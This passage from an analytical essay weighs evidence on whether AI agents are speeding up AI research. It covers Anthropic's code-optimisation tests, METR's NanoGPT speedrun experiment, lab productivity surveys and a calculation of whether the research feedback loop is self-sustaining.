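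Better training might eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and each system might also become a better researcher. Trammell therefore expects automation to speed up research greatly, and thinks it will probably lead to an explosion in technology, but he disputes the usual way of predicting when. To get the missing measurement, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

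### What AI has added to AI research so far

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

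This shows a very large improvement in Claude's ability to optimise code, but it does not mean that AI software became 52 times more efficient. The speed-up is measured against the supplied code, not the best code anyone has written. Code can also run faster by making better use of a chip, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. And a gain like this is hard to repeat, because the next model can add to it only by speeding up code that is already fast.

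Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains can run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest. Gains in one part of a process also matter less when another part does not improve. If a company spent half of its compute on work that AI made 52 times more efficient and could not improve the other half, its total compute needs would fall by slightly less than half.

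An independent test on code that people had already optimised gave a much smaller result. METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve a NanoGPT speedrun entry from March 2026, which trained its model in about 86 seconds. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make such an entry 1 per cent faster, costing roughly $2,500. It found that people start to achieve more than agents for the same money at a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the agent's model. At $3,000, the speed-up is only about 1.2 per cent.

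GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did find some, making progress with few resources at first and then largely stopping. METR thinks this happened because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running an agent twice does not double the gain. If this is right, these results already show, on a small scale, that research is difficult to divide among many copies.

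Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, which fits the view that compute limits automated research. But METR thinks its setup was wasteful because the agents had constant access to a group of powerful chips. More efficient experiments would have cut the cost, but METR doubts they would have raised the agents' largest speed-up. The estimate of human cost is rough, and the test did not include people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

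The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* compares the agents' few thousand dollars' worth of progress with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the speedrun, and notes that METR did not test the newest models. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest, suggests that this omission matters. Claude Fable 5 scored 81.7 per cent on the company's measure of progress, compared with 39.4 per cent for Opus 4.8. METR's result may therefore already understate what agents can do alone.

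Most of the evidence about research inside the leading laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR also judged their own productivity, and reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

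OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. From January to July, agents generally became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

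The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown too, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as AI removes other obstacles. Anthropic describes a similar limit in its own work, where doing the research now takes very little human time but still uses compute. Both companies have commercial reasons to present their systems as powerful, so these admissions are more credible than the largest speed-ups they report.

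### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether AI progress could now accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, so each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. They estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, which they use to measure capability. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15 per cent a point.

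To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If the older model did not help researchers at all and current models make them four times as productive, each point has added

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but that it appears to be strengthening.

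The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. If it has improved by a factor of 6 a year and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. At Anson Ho's best guess, a factor of 10, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the feedback would already sustain itself. But if researchers are only twice as productive, each point has added about 4 per cent, which is too little to sustain the feedback at any of these rates.

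I think "not yet" is still the better reading. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and even Anthropic considers it too high. Making people faster also speeds up research by less when experiments take time and chips. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, the same software progress implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

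METR's speedrun test supports the same conclusion, but it is not fully independent evidence, because Cunningham was also its first author. The calculation averages over a period in which AI went from providing little help to doing much of the coding, so the latest models may add more than 9 per cent per point. Outsiders can't check this because the laboratories have not published the necessary data, such as how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents.
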